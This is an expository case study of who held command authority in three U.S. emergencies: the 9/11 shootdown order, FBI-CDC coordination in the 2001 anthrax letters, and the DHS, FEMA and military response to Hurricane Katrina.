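Vice President Dick Cheney reached the conference room of the White House shelter shortly before 10:00. He and Bush both recalled a phone call soon afterward in which Bush authorized pilots to shoot down hijacked airliners. National Security Advisor Condoleezza Rice remembered hearing part of it. The 9/11 Commission dated the call to sometime before 10:10 to 10:15 but found no documentary evidence of it, and two people taking notes near Cheney did not record it.

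United 93 crashed at 10:03, but the Secret Service was still relying on its projected path. Between 10:10 and 10:15, a military aide told Cheney that the hijacked aircraft was 80 miles from Washington and asked for authority to engage it. Cheney agreed immediately, and agreed again when the aide reported it at 60 miles. Joshua Bolten, the deputy chief of staff, had not heard of any earlier decision by Bush and suggested that Cheney confirm the order with him. Cheney did so in a call that began at 10:18.

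The order bypassed Donald Rumsfeld, the secretary of defense, who would normally have passed it on. He had gone to help the injured outside the Pentagon. He spoke briefly with Bush soon after 10:00 without discussing a shootdown, and reached the NMCC shortly before 10:30.

The terms of the order changed as it passed down the chain of command. A White House officer told the NMCC that fighters could engage an inbound aircraft if they verified that it was hijacked. At 10:31, Arnold's staff sent the northeast sector an instant message authorizing pilots to shoot down aircraft that did not respond. An airliner that had not been hijacked but whose radio had failed might meet Arnold's condition but not the White House's.

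The sector did not pass the shootdown order to its pilots. Marr said he held it back because he was unaware of its ramifications, and two of his senior officers said they were unsure what the pilots would or should do with it. The pilots over Washington had instructions only to identify an aircraft's type and tail number, and shortly after 10:10 the sector had told them they did not have clearance to shoot. At 10:39 Cheney assured Rumsfeld that the pilots had the order and said he understood they had already shot down a couple of aircraft, but neither was true.

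Marr's superiors defended him at the 9/11 Commission hearing. General Ralph Eberhart, NORAD's commander, said the officers had worried as much about shooting down the wrong aircraft as about failing to stop a hijacked one. Arnold said pilots train to receive authority when they need it against a particular target, and the fighters over Washington had no target. Commissioner Timothy Roemer objected that introducing such an unusual order later could make a mistake more likely. The generals' concern was reasonable, because at about 10:30 Cheney authorized an attack on another supposed hijacked aircraft, 5 to 10 miles away, that turned out to be a medical evacuation helicopter.

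### The fighters from Andrews

Other pilots flew under much looser instructions. General David Wherley commanded the District of Columbia Air National Guard's fighter wing at Andrews Air Force Base in Maryland. He had heard secondhand that the Secret Service wanted fighters, so he called the agency. An agent had Wherley on one phone and a colleague at the White House on another, and relayed instructions that the colleague said came from Cheney. Wherley was to protect the White House and "take out" any aircraft that threatened the Capitol. He translated this as "weapons free," which left the decision to shoot to the lead pilot.

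The first Andrews fighter took off at 10:38, and Wherley gave the weapons-free instruction to pilots who launched from 10:42 onward. The Langley pilots, who were airborne at the same time, did not have permission to fire. Bush and Cheney told the Commission they had not known about the Andrews launch, and the Commission found no evidence that NORAD headquarters or the NMCC knew about it that morning.

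How dangerous this was is disputed. Commission staff believed that the fighters that launched at 10:42 were armed. Eberhart thought they might have had only training ammunition for the gun, and that missiles came with a later group. But even an unarmed Andrews fighter could have confused the Langley pilots, because the Langley pilots' commanders did not know it was there.

### The first official accounts

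In May 2003, NORAD officials told the Commission that the FAA had reported the hijacking of United 93 at 9:16 and of American 77 at 9:24, and that the Langley fighters had launched in response to one or both. By that account, the military had 47 minutes to deal with United 93 and 14 to deal with American 77.

Tapes and logs from both agencies contradicted this account. The hijackers had not yet seized United 93 at 9:16. The 9:24 report concerned American 11, which had already crashed. Neither the FAA nor the Defense Department had mentioned the pursuit of American 11 in any public timeline.

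Arnold, who had testified in 2003, told the 9/11 Commission in 2004, "I was wrong," and said he had not known about the sector's tape. Commissioner Jamie Gorelick replied that written logs, including those from his own headquarters, clearly showed why the fighters had launched. Senator Bob Kerrey suggested that the generals were "taking a bullet for the FAA." Eberhart denied any plot to mislead. Whatever its cause, the error made the connection between the two agencies appear to have worked.

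### Whether clearer authority would have changed the outcome

NORAD officials maintained that they would have stopped United 93 before it reached Washington. The 9/11 Commission doubted this. It estimated that without the passengers' revolt, the aircraft would probably have arrived between 10:13 and 10:23. The sector heard about the hijacking at 10:07. That would have left 6 to 16 minutes to find the aircraft, obtain authority and get an order to the pilots, who would then have had to authenticate it, intercept the aircraft and fire. Cheney's authorization did not reach the sector until 10:31. The Langley pilots did not know that the threat came from airliners, and their leader suspected a Russian cruise missile when he saw the Pentagon burning.

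If Marr had held shootdown authority from the start, he would not have had to wait for permission, but his staff would still have had to locate United 93 and brief the pilots. A call from Cleveland to the military at 9:36 would have helped much more, giving it at least 37 minutes before the aircraft could reach Washington. Cheney's order took roughly 20 minutes to get from the shelter to the sector, but even an order that slow might have arrived in time if somebody had reached Bush or Cheney early enough.

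Shootdown authority would have made less difference to the other three flights. The military did not know that American 11's hijackers meant to crash the plane, had no warning about United 175, and had no fighters close enough to American 77. Arnold said that in an emergency he would have ordered a shootdown himself, but the Commission thought it unlikely that NORAD's commanders would have done so without word from the White House.

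Eberhart was more confident, telling the hearing that fighters could have shot down all four aircraft if the FAA had reported each hijacking as soon as it knew. But he accepted the Commission chairman's summary of the warning times this would have given him, which included 47 minutes for United 93. That warning would have come about 12 minutes before the hijackers took over the plane, so his estimate relied on information the FAA could not have had.

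The protocol required top-level approval both to launch fighters and to shoot down an aircraft. Launching fighters early does little harm because commanders can recall them, and Marr and Arnold got the Otis pair ordered into the air within eight minutes of Boston's call. A shootdown is irreversible, and the false reports about American 11 and the helicopter are good reasons to let very few people order one, but those people must be reachable and know what the controllers know. An order to shut down an AI service would be harder to reverse than a fighter launch but easier to reverse than a shootdown.

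### What the agencies changed

Belger testified that the FAA began making changes the next day. It set up direct lines between its field centers and NORAD and told controllers to immediately report even slight course deviations or radio problems. It also opened a 24-hour line so that all the agencies could hear the same information. NORAD connected almost 100 more radars to its command centers, and Eberhart said that his commanders could launch fighters without waiting for the FAA to ask. He estimated that with these changes NORAD would have at least 17 minutes' notice of a hijacking like American 11, and that fighters would be in position to fire for eight of those minutes.

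It is less clear how far the power to order a shootdown moved down the chain of command. When Senator Slade Gorton asked whether the chain was now shorter, Eberhart agreed, but he described faster reporting and earlier launches and did not say in that answer who could order a pilot to fire.

Belger was not sure that the agencies had settled who would make decisions. The new Transportation Security Administration had taken over security powers from the FAA, the Defense Department had a larger role, and the FBI was still involved. He urged them to practice together often, so that nobody would hesitate over who was in charge.

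Sliney, who by 2004 was managing air traffic around New York, described a recent example. A few weeks before the hearing, his staff saw an unidentified aircraft approaching the city at 16,000 feet, and the report reached NORAD immediately. A NORAD official asked Sliney whether he was requesting military intervention. He did not know whether he had the authority to do so, so he asked NORAD and FAA headquarters over a shared line. After several minutes they told him that he did, if there was no time to consult. By then the aircraft was southeast of Manhattan. It turned out to be on a civilian photography flight.

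## The FBI and the CDC in the 2001 anthrax letters

On October 4, 2001, three weeks after the September 11 hijackings, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) confirmed that an employee of a tabloid publisher in Boca Raton, Florida, had inhalation anthrax. The patient died the next day. It was the first inhalation case reported in the United States since 1976. Anthrax is a bacterial disease that people normally catch from animals or animal products. Its dormant cells, called spores, cause a readily treatable infection when they enter a cut but are often fatal when inhaled. The CDC, part of HHS, tracks and investigates disease across the country.

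On October 12 the FBI received an anthrax letter addressed to Tom Brokaw, the NBC News anchor in New York. Three days later an aide to Tom Daschle, the Senate majority leader, opened another in the Hart Senate Office Building. That letter had passed through Brentwood, a mail center in Washington with about 2,500 employees. On October 21 the CDC confirmed that one of them had inhalation anthrax, and the Postal Service closed the sorting floor within hours. Two Brentwood workers died, the first that day.

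At least four letters caused 22 cases of anthrax in the fall of 2001, 11 of them in the lungs, and killed five people, according to *U.S. Postal Service* (2004), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress. Nine of the 22 patients were postal employees.

### Overt and covert attacks

Who first takes charge after a biological attack depends on how it is discovered. *Collaboration Between Public Health and Law Enforcement* (Butler, Cohen and colleagues, 2002), a paper by CDC and FBI staff, distinguishes between overt and covert attacks. An attack is overt if the attacker announces it or if its nature is obvious, as when the Aum Shinrikyo cult released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. The police usually learn of an overt attack first, lead the initial response and notify health officials. They may restrict access to the site to protect evidence.

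The first sign of a covert attack may be sick people. Health officials then lead the response because it looks like an ordinary outbreak, and they may not call the police until much later. When members of a religious cult in Oregon contaminated salad bars with salmonella in the 1980s, investigators thought the outbreak was natural and recognized the crime only after the cult's leader accused some of his followers.

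The anthrax attacks changed from covert to overt in 11 days. The first Florida case could have been natural, so health officials took the lead. They still told the police, because inhalation anthrax was so rare and September 11 so recent. A second suspected case in Florida made a crime much more likely, and the FBI became much more involved. After the Daschle letter, the Hart Building became a crime scene. Butler and colleagues write that health officials there mainly dealt with the consequences and gave the FBI technical help. In their account, the lead shifted because of these discoveries, without the kind of formal decision the Attorney General must now make after an aircraft accident.

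A letter doesn't fit neatly into either category because it moves. The Daschle letter was an overt attack in the Hart Building but a covert one at Brentwood, where it had passed through the sorting machines unnoticed. Postal rules had a similar gap. Guidance from 1999 required managers to evacuate a building promptly if someone found a suspicious letter or a powder spill. Nobody had found either at Brentwood, so the Postal Service concluded that the guidance did not apply and relied on health officials to assess the danger.

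### Three claims to the lead

Senator Max Cleland of Georgia, the CDC's home state, blamed conflicting federal laws for the trouble between the agencies. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthrax Teamwork Is a Struggle* reported that November that, according to Cleland, a law from the year before made the CDC the lead agency in a bioterrorist attack, an executive order from President Bush gave the lead to the Justice Department, and another Bush order put Tom Ridge, the new White House director of homeland security, in charge.

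The texts conflict less than Cleland suggested. The law was probably the Public Health Threats and Emergencies Act of November 2000, which one of its sponsors told a U.S. Senate hearing was meant to strengthen the country's capacity to respond to bioterrorism. It dealt mostly with preparedness, gave its emergency powers to the Secretary of HHS, and did not put the CDC in charge of other departments. In another report of Cleland's argument, Government Executive's *Senators want better guidelines for responding to bioterrorism* (2001), he says only that the law put the CDC on the front line, which is a more accurate description of the law.

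The Justice Department had the strongest claim to an overall lead. Its claim dated from 1995, when President Clinton gave the FBI the lead in terrorist incidents in PDD-39. Ridge's claim came from Executive Order 13228, which President Bush signed on October 8, 2001. The order made Ridge responsible for coordinating the response to terrorist attacks but left the departments' existing powers unchanged.

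On paper, the FBI led, HHS had the public health powers, and Ridge could coordinate them. In October he called both sides to a White House meeting and told them to improve their relations. But his office was just starting up, and GAO reports that it had limited involvement in the response. The January 2001 terrorism plan was a more serious source of confusion, because it included public health and safety in crisis management, which was the FBI's job.

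Cleland planned a bill to make the CDC the "primary responder" in bioterrorism cases, with first access to the crime scene so that it could judge the health risk. The bill would have required the FBI to give up some authority, according to KFF Health News' *Sen. Cleland to Sponsor Legislation Giving CDC ‘Primary Responder’ Role*.

### Evidence

The FBI sent the powder from the letter to Senator Tom Daschle to the U.S. Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases at Fort Detrick, Maryland, instead of the CDC's laboratory in Atlanta. Health officials therefore learned the results later than the criminal investigators, and then lost more time working out what the results meant.

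Mitchell Cohen, the CDC's liaison to the FBI on anthrax and a co-author of the 2002 paper, saw only photographs of the Brokaw letter. The CDC's director, Jeffrey Koplan, wrote to Senator Grassley that no CDC staff had gone to the Army laboratory to watch the tests. Both accounts appear in The Nation's *The Anthrax Fumble*, an opinion piece that blames the FBI for shutting out the CDC. But according to the same article, the FBI already had a practice of automatically alerting the Army laboratory when a crime involved a dangerous organism, and the laboratory was one of only two in the country with the top rating for such work.

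The choice also carried a risk, which nobody seems to have weighed at the time, that the evidence the FBI was protecting would never reach a jury. The Justice Department eventually concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at the Army institute, had mailed the letters, and it closed the case in 2010. Ivins had killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so there was no trial.

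After anthrax turned up in a mail bin at the post office in Princeton, New Jersey, the FBI and the health agencies could not agree on who should take swabs. Both did, so the state laboratory had to process two batches. George DiFerdinando, the state's acting health commissioner, said his department had used its own samples for health decisions and that the FBI could "hold onto their samples if they need to go to court."

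New Jersey also took its own swabs at a post office in Ewing, because after two weeks the Army laboratory still had not processed the FBI's samples from there. That delay may have had little to do with rivalry. Laboratories across the country tested more than 120,000 samples between October and December, according to GAO's *Bioterrorism* (2003), a review of the public health response. Most of the samples were powders and swabs from buildings. The Army laboratory was set up to test specimens from patients and had to work out procedures for things like keyboards and telephones as it went along.

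### What health investigators could not find out

Epidemiologists need to know quickly who may have been exposed and to what. In New York, the FBI told city health officials about a suspicious letter at NBC only after a private doctor had reported that a network employee might have a skin infection. Health officials in Washington learned from the news that investigators had found spores in the mail rooms of several federal agencies. Larry Siegel, a senior official in the city's health department, thought his staff would have been better able to anticipate problems if they had been connected to the criminal inquiry.

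The Postal Service had a similar complaint. Deborah Wilhite, one of its senior vice presidents, said the agency learned from the media on October 12 and October 15 that anthrax was arriving by mail in New York and Washington.

Much of this came from rules and equipment. Few health investigators had the security clearances, secure telephones or secure fax lines they needed to receive sensitive information. Local officials in one affected area told GAO that the FBI had withheld details from them because they lacked clearances, and that knowing more about the spores earlier might have changed their response. Most health officials were also unfamiliar with the chain of custody that prosecutors need, so a doctor's specimen could show that a patient had anthrax but be of little use in court.

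The two professions also had different reasons for secrecy. Health officials keep patients' medical details private but publish their findings for other scientists to check. The FBI protects witnesses and informants and tries to keep the details of a case out of the news until trial.

FBI officials said that they passed on anything that might affect public health and kept back only what mattered to the criminal case. But someone had to sort the information, and some of it mattered to both. The size of the particles in the Daschle letter could help identify the person who made the powder, and it also helped determine whether mail workers might inhale it. An agent without medical training could easily have missed the risk to mail workers.

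Local and state officials told GAO that communication among response agencies was generally effective, and several credited earlier drills, emergencies and hoaxes. They also complained that they sometimes could not get information because of the criminal investigation. A county health director could therefore work well with the local police and fire chiefs without knowing what the Army had found. Coordination with postal officials and unions was worse, partly because many local plans had not included them.

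### Public warnings

Health officials in Florida stopped giving press briefings when the FBI took over. According to Cleland, the FBI had urged them to keep quiet to protect the investigation. Jean Malecki, who directed the Palm Beach County health department, said that after this "there really was no public health message out there." Officials elsewhere worried that they would lose the public's trust by withholding information.

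Florida's health officials still had other ways to reach people. They alerted every hospital, tried to fax a letter to every licensed doctor in the state, opened a toll-free line and had doctors answer questions on a website. A report prepared for the Defense Department credited these steps with helping to uncover the second Florida case. Ending the briefings harmed the public's understanding of the risk more than it harmed the medical response.

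Several senators wanted the government to inform the public through a single source. Their main example was the Army's changing description of the Daschle powder. An Army researcher called it "weaponized" on October 15, and the word leaked to the press. A day later, after more tests, the Army switched to "professionally done" and "energetic". Senator Hillary Clinton asked for one credible spokesperson with a medical background.

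That would have made the message more consistent but not necessarily more accurate. On October 18 the Postmaster General held a press conference at Brentwood with a deputy director of the FBI and the Chief Postal Inspector, and assured the staff that they were not at risk of inhalation anthrax. The Postal Service and the FBI supported the same message, which matched the CDC's advice, but it was wrong. The participants in the press conference were later advised to take antibiotics because they might have been exposed in the building.

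The CDC caused some of its own trouble with the public. Its procedure for clearing announcements was slow, and its alert network reached every local health department in only 13 states. Its staff also disagreed about how long people should take antibiotics but did not explain that uncertainty to the people taking them.

### Whether the dispute cost lives at Brentwood

The Nation argued that if the CDC had examined the powder, it would have foreseen the danger to mail workers, given them antibiotics and perhaps closed Brentwood days earlier. Julie Gerberding, a senior CDC official, partly supported this. She told Grassley's staff that somebody should have examined the anthrax before the CDC made predictions about public health, and that CDC specialists would have measured the concentration of bacteria and looked for additives that would help the powder float.

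GAO established most of the main findings, and their timing shows how much the FBI and the Army could have shared before Brentwood closed.

| Date | Army and FBI | CDC and Postal Service |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 16 | Army scientists tell the FBI and CDC that the powder goes "poof" | CDC still expects a sealed letter to pose little risk |
| October 17–18 | | Postal Service arranges tests at Brentwood, which the CDC considers unnecessary; two quick tests are negative |
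| October 19 | Army tells the FBI that some particles are as small as 1 micron | |
| October 21 | | CDC confirms a case at Brentwood; sorting floor closes |
| October 22 | Army gives the FBI its written report | Positive results arrive from other samples taken on October 18 |
| October 23 | FBI finds that pores in the envelopes are larger than some particles | |

The particle size was important, and the health agencies did not receive it until after Brentwood had closed, a delay of at least two days. But the FBI could not have shared the envelope finding any earlier, because it did not have the results until October 23.

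The October 16 call described in The Nation makes it harder to blame withheld information for the CDC's mistaken prediction of limited spread. The CDC heard that day that the powder became airborne easily. The Army scientists, who had direct access to the powder, made the same mistake because the FBI had told them that the letter was well sealed.

Both believed that unopened letters were safe, which seemed reasonable at the time. No postal worker had fallen ill in Florida or New York. The recovered letters were taped shut, which suggested that the danger began when somebody opened them. Natural anthrax spores tend to clump together, and scientists thought a person had to inhale thousands of them to fall ill. The CDC also assumed that every letter contained the same powder, but the NBC powder was brown and granular, while the Daschle powder was white and much finer. On October 15, New Jersey's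 state epidemiologist told postal workers that the chance of catching anthrax from an unopened envelope was "infinitesimal".

Few people outside the government had anticipated the danger either. According to Government Executive's *A New Vulnerability* (2001), no recent expert report had identified the mail as a possible route for bioterrorism. Inspectors had dealt with 178 anthrax threats against abortion clinics in 1999 and 2000, but all were hoaxes, so inspectors learned nothing from them about what real spores would do in a sorting machine. Those machines squeeze about 37,000 letters an hour between belts and rollers, and at the time workers cleaned them with compressed air.

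Some Brentwood employees thought officials should have recognized the danger without a secret laboratory report, because anyone could see that the machines shook dust out of sealed mail.

Palm Beach County is the best comparison. On October 12, its health department began offering antibiotics to the postal workers most likely to have handled the publisher's mail, three days before tests confirmed contamination at any of their facilities. Investigators never found a letter there, so the county had less physical evidence than the CDC had in Washington. Malecki reasoned that the only risk of acting early was criticism for wasting public money.

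The Postal Service says that before Brentwood closed, it asked health officials for nasal swabs and medication, and they answered that neither was necessary. Vincent Sombrotto, president of the letter carriers' union, told a U.S. Senate hearing that the CDC had given the same answer regarding 90 carriers at the New York post office that served NBC. Those carriers received tests and drugs only after the union kept pressing.

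Capitol Hill staff received swabs and antibiotics quickly, and the Hart Building closed within a day. Many postal workers saw this as unequal treatment. GAO pointed out that the circumstances differed, because Daschle's staff could see the powder. But the decision-makers also differed. The Attending Physician of the Capitol was responsible for Congress, the Postal Service made its own decisions on the CDC's advice, and nobody was responsible for everyone along the letter's route.

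Closing Brentwood a few days earlier would not have undone the exposure, since the letter had gone through before Daschle's aide opened it. Early antibiotics were the main chance to save the two men, because the drugs often fail once the bacteria have produced too much toxin. If the CDC had learned the particle size on October 19 and acted on it the same day, treatment could have started two days sooner. Nobody can say whether that would have been soon enough to save them.

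CDC officials later told GAO that they would probably have decided differently if they had known more about the powder or had better understood what they did know. One of them told a House subcommittee in 2002 that the CDC "clearly did not know what we did not know". The evidence points to the mistaken belief about sealed letters as the main cause of the deaths. The FBI's secrecy made that belief harder to correct in the last two days, so it may have contributed to them, but it goes too far to say it caused them.

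### Joint investigations

The agencies had begun cooperating more before Brentwood closed. From October 12 a senior CDC epidemiologist worked at FBI headquarters or the Washington field office, helping pass on information and assess new threats. The CDC later made its liaison to the FBI a permanent post, and the two agencies trained together.

In several places that fall, an epidemiologist also joined an FBI agent or police officer to interview patients and people who might have been exposed. Separate interviews can produce conflicting statements, which a defense lawyer can use to challenge a witness in court. But a patient may not want to admit to illegal drug use in front of an agent. Butler and colleagues therefore recommended joint interviews that also gave the patient a chance to speak privately with the health official.

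The Laboratory Response Network was meant to let one test serve both the criminal and the public health investigations. The CDC, the Defense Department and the Association of Public Health Laboratories established it in 1999, and it had about 100 member laboratories in 2003. The laboratories use the same procedures and materials, which makes it harder for a defendant to challenge a result in court on the grounds that another laboratory tests differently. In principle, the shared methods also remove the need for two sets of swabs.

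The FBI and the CDC later produced a *Joint Criminal and Epidemiological Investigations Handbook*, which explains how to exchange information, assess a threat together and conduct joint interviews.

Some evidence suggests that these measures help. Joint interviews reduced how many times people had to answer questions. A New York City health official credited existing relationships with FBI field offices for better communication. GAO found that placing CDC and postal liaisons at FBI headquarters sped up information sharing. The laboratory network handled a very large number of samples, although some member labs lacked the equipment or protocols to test for anthrax.

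Most of this is the participants' own assessment, and none of it compares joint investigations with separate ones. The 2001 record also gives reasons for caution. The CDC's epidemiologist had been at the FBI for a week when the Army reported the particle size, but the information did not reach the health agencies in time. The laboratory network was already two years old when New Jersey processed its duplicate swabs.

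The Postal Service's safety manager told GAO that the service had learned not to wait for others before acting. In November 2003 it closed 11 facilities after a preliminary test at a Navy mail center suggested anthrax, without waiting for confirmation. Its written guidance, revised the next month, called for evacuating a building on a "strong" suspicion of a release but did not define "strong."

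## DHS, FEMA and the military after Hurricane Katrina

Officials had more warning of Hurricane Katrina than of any of the earlier emergencies. Two days before the storm reached Louisiana on August 29, 2005, the National Weather Service predicted it would hit New Orleans as a category 4 or 5 hurricane. The federal government also had a new plan for deciding who would lead. The hurricane still killed more than 1,500 people, and tens of thousands on the Gulf Coast went without essentials for almost a week, according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Hurricane Katrina* (2006). Levee breaches flooded about 80 percent of New Orleans with 6 to 20 feet of water, according to the White House's review, *The Federal Response to Hurricane Katrina*.

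### A plan with two field leaders

President Bush had told the Secretary of Homeland Security in HSPD-5 to write a single plan for all domestic incidents. DHS published the National Response Plan in January 2005, and it took full effect on April 14, four and a half months before the storm. It was more than 400 pages long, and the heads of 30 federal agencies signed it. The Federal Coordinating Officer (FCO) had led the federal response on the ground under the plan it replaced.

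The planners kept the Federal Coordinating Officer (FCO) and added the Principal Federal Official (PFO). An FCO had legal authority to assess what relief people most urgently needed, set up field offices, coordinate aid and commit federal money. The PFO was supposed to lead but had no statutory authority, and the FCO only had to "work closely with" him. If the Secretary of Homeland Security named no PFO, the FCO led.

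Senate investigators complained in *Failures in National Response Plan* that the plan gave both officials coordinating duties without clearly separating them. If an FCO had promised a convoy of water to one Louisiana parish (county) and the PFO had wanted it sent to another, the plan would not have made clear whose decision counted.

DHS had some warning of this. In April 2005, its TOPOFF 3 exercise simulated a plague outbreak in New Jersey and a chemical attack in Connecticut. The department's own report the next month described confusion at all levels about roles and responsibilities. Its inspector general later singled out confusion over the roles of the Principal Federal Official (PFO) and the Federal Coordinating Officer (FCO).

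### Chertoff's memo of August 30

On Saturday, August 27, Bush declared an emergency in parts of Louisiana. FEMA's William Lokey was the Federal Coordinating Officer (FCO) there, and Bill Carwile was the FCO in Mississippi. Homeland Security Secretary Michael Chertoff did not name a Principal Federal Official (PFO) until Tuesday, August 30, about 36 hours after landfall. In a memo to other departments, he gave the post to FEMA director Michael Brown. He also declared Katrina an Incident of National Significance, the National Response Plan's term for an event that needs a coordinated federal response.

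Knight Ridder reporters obtained the memo that September. According to their article in the Sun Journal, Chertoff could have ordered agencies to act before landfall without a request from the states, while Brown had only limited authority to do so until Tuesday. Julius Becton, who ran FEMA under President Reagan, told them that people could die because of any delay, though he did not know how many. A DHS spokesman denied that bureaucracy had slowed the response. He said the Coast Guard was already rescuing people and FEMA had already sent staff and supplies.

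Senate investigators found that Chertoff's declaration was redundant. Under the plan, any presidential declaration under the Stafford Act automatically made an event an Incident of National Significance, so Katrina had been one since Saturday. Chertoff agreed, and testified that he had wanted a formal record before a cabinet meeting. Robert Stephan, who had led the writing of the plan, said his staff drafted the memo only to appoint Brown and that somebody in Chertoff's office added the declaration. *A Failure of Initiative*, the House report, criticized Chertoff for not making the designation by Saturday, so the two inquiries disagreed about whether anyone had to make it.

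The plan's wording supports the Senate's account, in which an automatic trigger had already worked but the Secretary's office did not understand that it had. In the press account, a missing signature held back federal power for a day and a half, which implies that a faster or automatic trigger would have solved the problem. But Brown's appointment could not have released much power, because a principal federal official could not give orders to other agencies and the federal coordinating officers were already leading in their states.

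The reporters had a stronger case that Chertoff had options he did not use. Under the plan's Catastrophic Incident Annex, agencies were to send help without waiting for states to ask, but Chertoff had to activate the annex first, and he never did. DHS later argued that the annex was only for disasters that strike without notice, since governors who have warning can say what they need. The annex contained no such limit. David Walker, the head of GAO, testified that being less proactive about a disaster the government could see coming "just defies common sense."

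Activating the annex would mainly have been an instruction to agency staff to stop waiting for paperwork, without giving agencies any new legal powers. Some staff acted without the paperwork anyway. Carwile accepted water and ice for Mississippi from Florida's emergency director, Craig Fugate, and promised to sort out the forms later. In Louisiana, FEMA hired more than 100 ambulances that the state had not requested. But other FEMA officials did not act on spoken requests because they expected written ones to follow, and a clear instruction from Chertoff might have changed that.

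### Brown's calls to the White House

Chertoff called Brown his "battlefield commander," although the plan gave a PFO no command authority. The appointment also broke two of the plan's rules. Brown remained director of FEMA, although a PFO was supposed to give up his normal duties, and he had not taken the training course that the plan normally required. Chertoff and his deputy argued that the two jobs complemented each other, but the director of FEMA also had to be ready for other disasters, and Hurricane Rita threatened the same coast within weeks.

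Brown disliked the new system and tried to work around it. He told senators in February 2006 that he had not gone to Chertoff for help on the day of landfall because he got things done by asking the White House. That had worked during the Florida hurricanes of 2004. He would call Andrew Card, the president's chief of staff, or Card's deputy, Joe Hagin, and the Pentagon would then call him to confirm that it was acting.

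Brown had some reason to go to the White House instead of Chertoff. *Additional Views*, a statement that Lieberman, Levin and four other senators added to the Senate's report, argues that only the president, or staff acting for him, can order every federal agency to act and settle disputes between them. Brown could get the backing of that authority by calling the White House, while Chertoff could offer him only more coordination. According to the statement, Brown testified that he made some 30 calls to Bush, Card, Hagin and other senior White House officials over the weekend before landfall.

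This time, bypassing Chertoff did not work. Brown testified that Card answered one request by telling him to follow the chain of command. He also admitted that he had no particular reason to think the regular channels would have failed. When Card emailed on the night of August 29 to ask whether he wanted anything done, Brown made no request. Avoiding Chertoff also cut Brown off from the official whom the plan made responsible for the whole federal response.

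Chertoff's memo suggests that he was unsure of his own role. He wrote that President Bush had set up a White House task force and that DHS would be part of it and "assist". The next day Bush announced that Chertoff would chair the task force.

### Allen's two appointments

On September 9, Chertoff replaced Brown as PFO with Vice Admiral Thad Allen of the Coast Guard. Lokey and his deputy, Scott Wells, told House investigators that Brown had stayed within the PFO's role but that Allen began directing operations immediately. Allen set up a command in New Orleans, separate from the joint office where Lokey worked with Jeff Smith, Louisiana's coordinating officer. Smith counted "three separate Federal commands": Lokey's, Allen's and the military's.

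DHS then discovered that Allen could not commit federal money, because only an FCO could. The administration solved this by also making him FCO for Louisiana, Mississippi and Alabama, and the three existing FCOs became his deputies. The Senate investigators date the appointment to about three weeks after he became PFO, and *A Failure of Initiative* dates it to almost two weeks after.

One person now held both the title and the legal powers, which ended the ambiguity. But Stephan said the planners had never considered such an arrangement, and it caused trouble in Mississippi, where Carwile resigned over the changes. Carwile believed that an FCO had to work closely with one state's officials, and he said Allen had paid no attention to Mississippi before taking over there.

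The dates make it hard to blame the rivalry between the two posts for many deaths, although Roller reports that the official review did so. Rescuers had emptied the Superdome and the city's other main gathering points by September 3, six days before Allen took over. There was some friction before then, because Brown kept FEMA's mobile command trailer for his own work. Lokey's team could rarely use it to meet state officials and held many meetings in hallways, but this was a much smaller problem than the shortage of boats and buses.

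### Police, doctors and the Pentagon's objection

The National Response Plan divided relief work into 15 emergency support functions, such as communications or search and rescue, and normally gave each one a single lead agency. For public safety and security, DHS and the Justice Department shared the lead. The plan did not explain how they should divide the work, and the departments did not settle this before the storm. According to *Failures in National Response Plan*, the unclear division of work caused significant confusion and contributed to the late arrival of federal law enforcement.

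On August 30 the head of the Louisiana State Police wrote to the director of the FBI asking for "any assistance you can provide." A senior Justice Department official later said the department had been limited in how it could help because the request had not come sooner and from the governor. Lieberman and colleagues found emails from DHS officers that suggested a "turf war" with the FBI, at least for a time. They could not establish how serious it was because the Justice Department gave them few of the FBI's emails.

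Responsibilities for medical help overlapped in a different way. The plan made the Department of Health and Human Services responsible for public health and medical services, but the disaster medical teams belonged to FEMA, so the department did not control some of the main people it needed. The two agencies did little to coordinate where the teams should wait before the storm or go after it.

Another disagreement delayed the plan's supplement for catastrophes, which listed hour by hour what each agency should send. Planners had almost finished the supplement by late 2004, but the Pentagon would not approve it until the agencies settled who would pay for certain medical care in a public health emergency. The agencies signed an agreement around September 6, 2005, eight days after landfall, apparently only because White House staff had intervened. DHS still did not issue the supplement.

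### Who was in charge at the Superdome

Thousands of people took shelter in the Superdome, a stadium in New Orleans. National Guard and city police officers there could talk face to face, but they still gave opposite accounts of who was in charge. Two Guard officers who ran security told House investigators that the police led and the Guard supported them. Lonnie Swain, the senior police officer there, said the Guard had always led, with the police in support. City officials added that the state owned the stadium, so a state force would naturally be in charge.

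Wells arrived on Wednesday, August 31, and found "nobody in charge, and no unified command." He said there was no system for collecting requests, deciding which were most urgent and passing them on. This dispute was unusual because each side gave the lead to the other. Being in the same building did not help, since neither recognized that the question of who led was still undecided.

The same confusion affected other places where people gathered. By September 1, between 6,000 and 7,000 people were at a highway interchange called the Cloverleaf, some dropped off by rescue helicopters and boats. Two state police officials who worked there did not know who was in command or which agency had set up the medical station. At the Convention Center, no agency tried to establish command until September 2.

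The evacuation of the Superdome is the clearest case in which a command problem cost time. *A Failure of Initiative* describes the sequence:

1. On Tuesday, August 30, Phil Parr, who led FEMA's advance team in the city, saw water reaching the stadium and realized that everyone would have to leave.
2. Parr and a Guard officer worked through most of the night on a plan to use helicopters. They expected the evacuation to take 30 hours and were ready to start on Wednesday morning.
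3. Governor Kathleen Blanco had meanwhile told Major General Bennett Landreneau, who commanded the Louisiana Guard, to ask for active-duty troops. He made the request directly to Lieutenant General Russel Honoré, without going through FEMA.
4. Early on Wednesday, Landreneau told the Guard officers at the Superdome to stop planning because Honoré would take charge.

Parr estimated that the change of plan delayed the evacuation by 24 hours, though nobody can test whether his own plan would have stayed on schedule. But the change did make people wait when a workable alternative was ready, and the FEMA official at the scene didn't know about the request that led to the change.

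Separate commands did not always cause harm. The Coast Guard and the National Guard ran their helicopter rescues from different bases, and the Coast Guard captain in charge thought this divided the work effectively. But nobody coordinated where crews should take the people they rescued, and some of those people spent days in shelters or on high ground without food or water.

### The National Guard and the active-duty troops

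National Guard troops answer to their governor unless the president takes them into federal service. Active-duty troops answer to the president, and the law generally prevents them from acting as police. After Katrina, Landreneau commanded the Guard in Louisiana under Governor Blanco, and Honoré commanded the active-duty Joint Task Force Katrina from a Navy ship docked at New Orleans. According to Northern Command, which manages the military's response to domestic disasters, the Guard force across the disaster area was much larger than the active-duty force.

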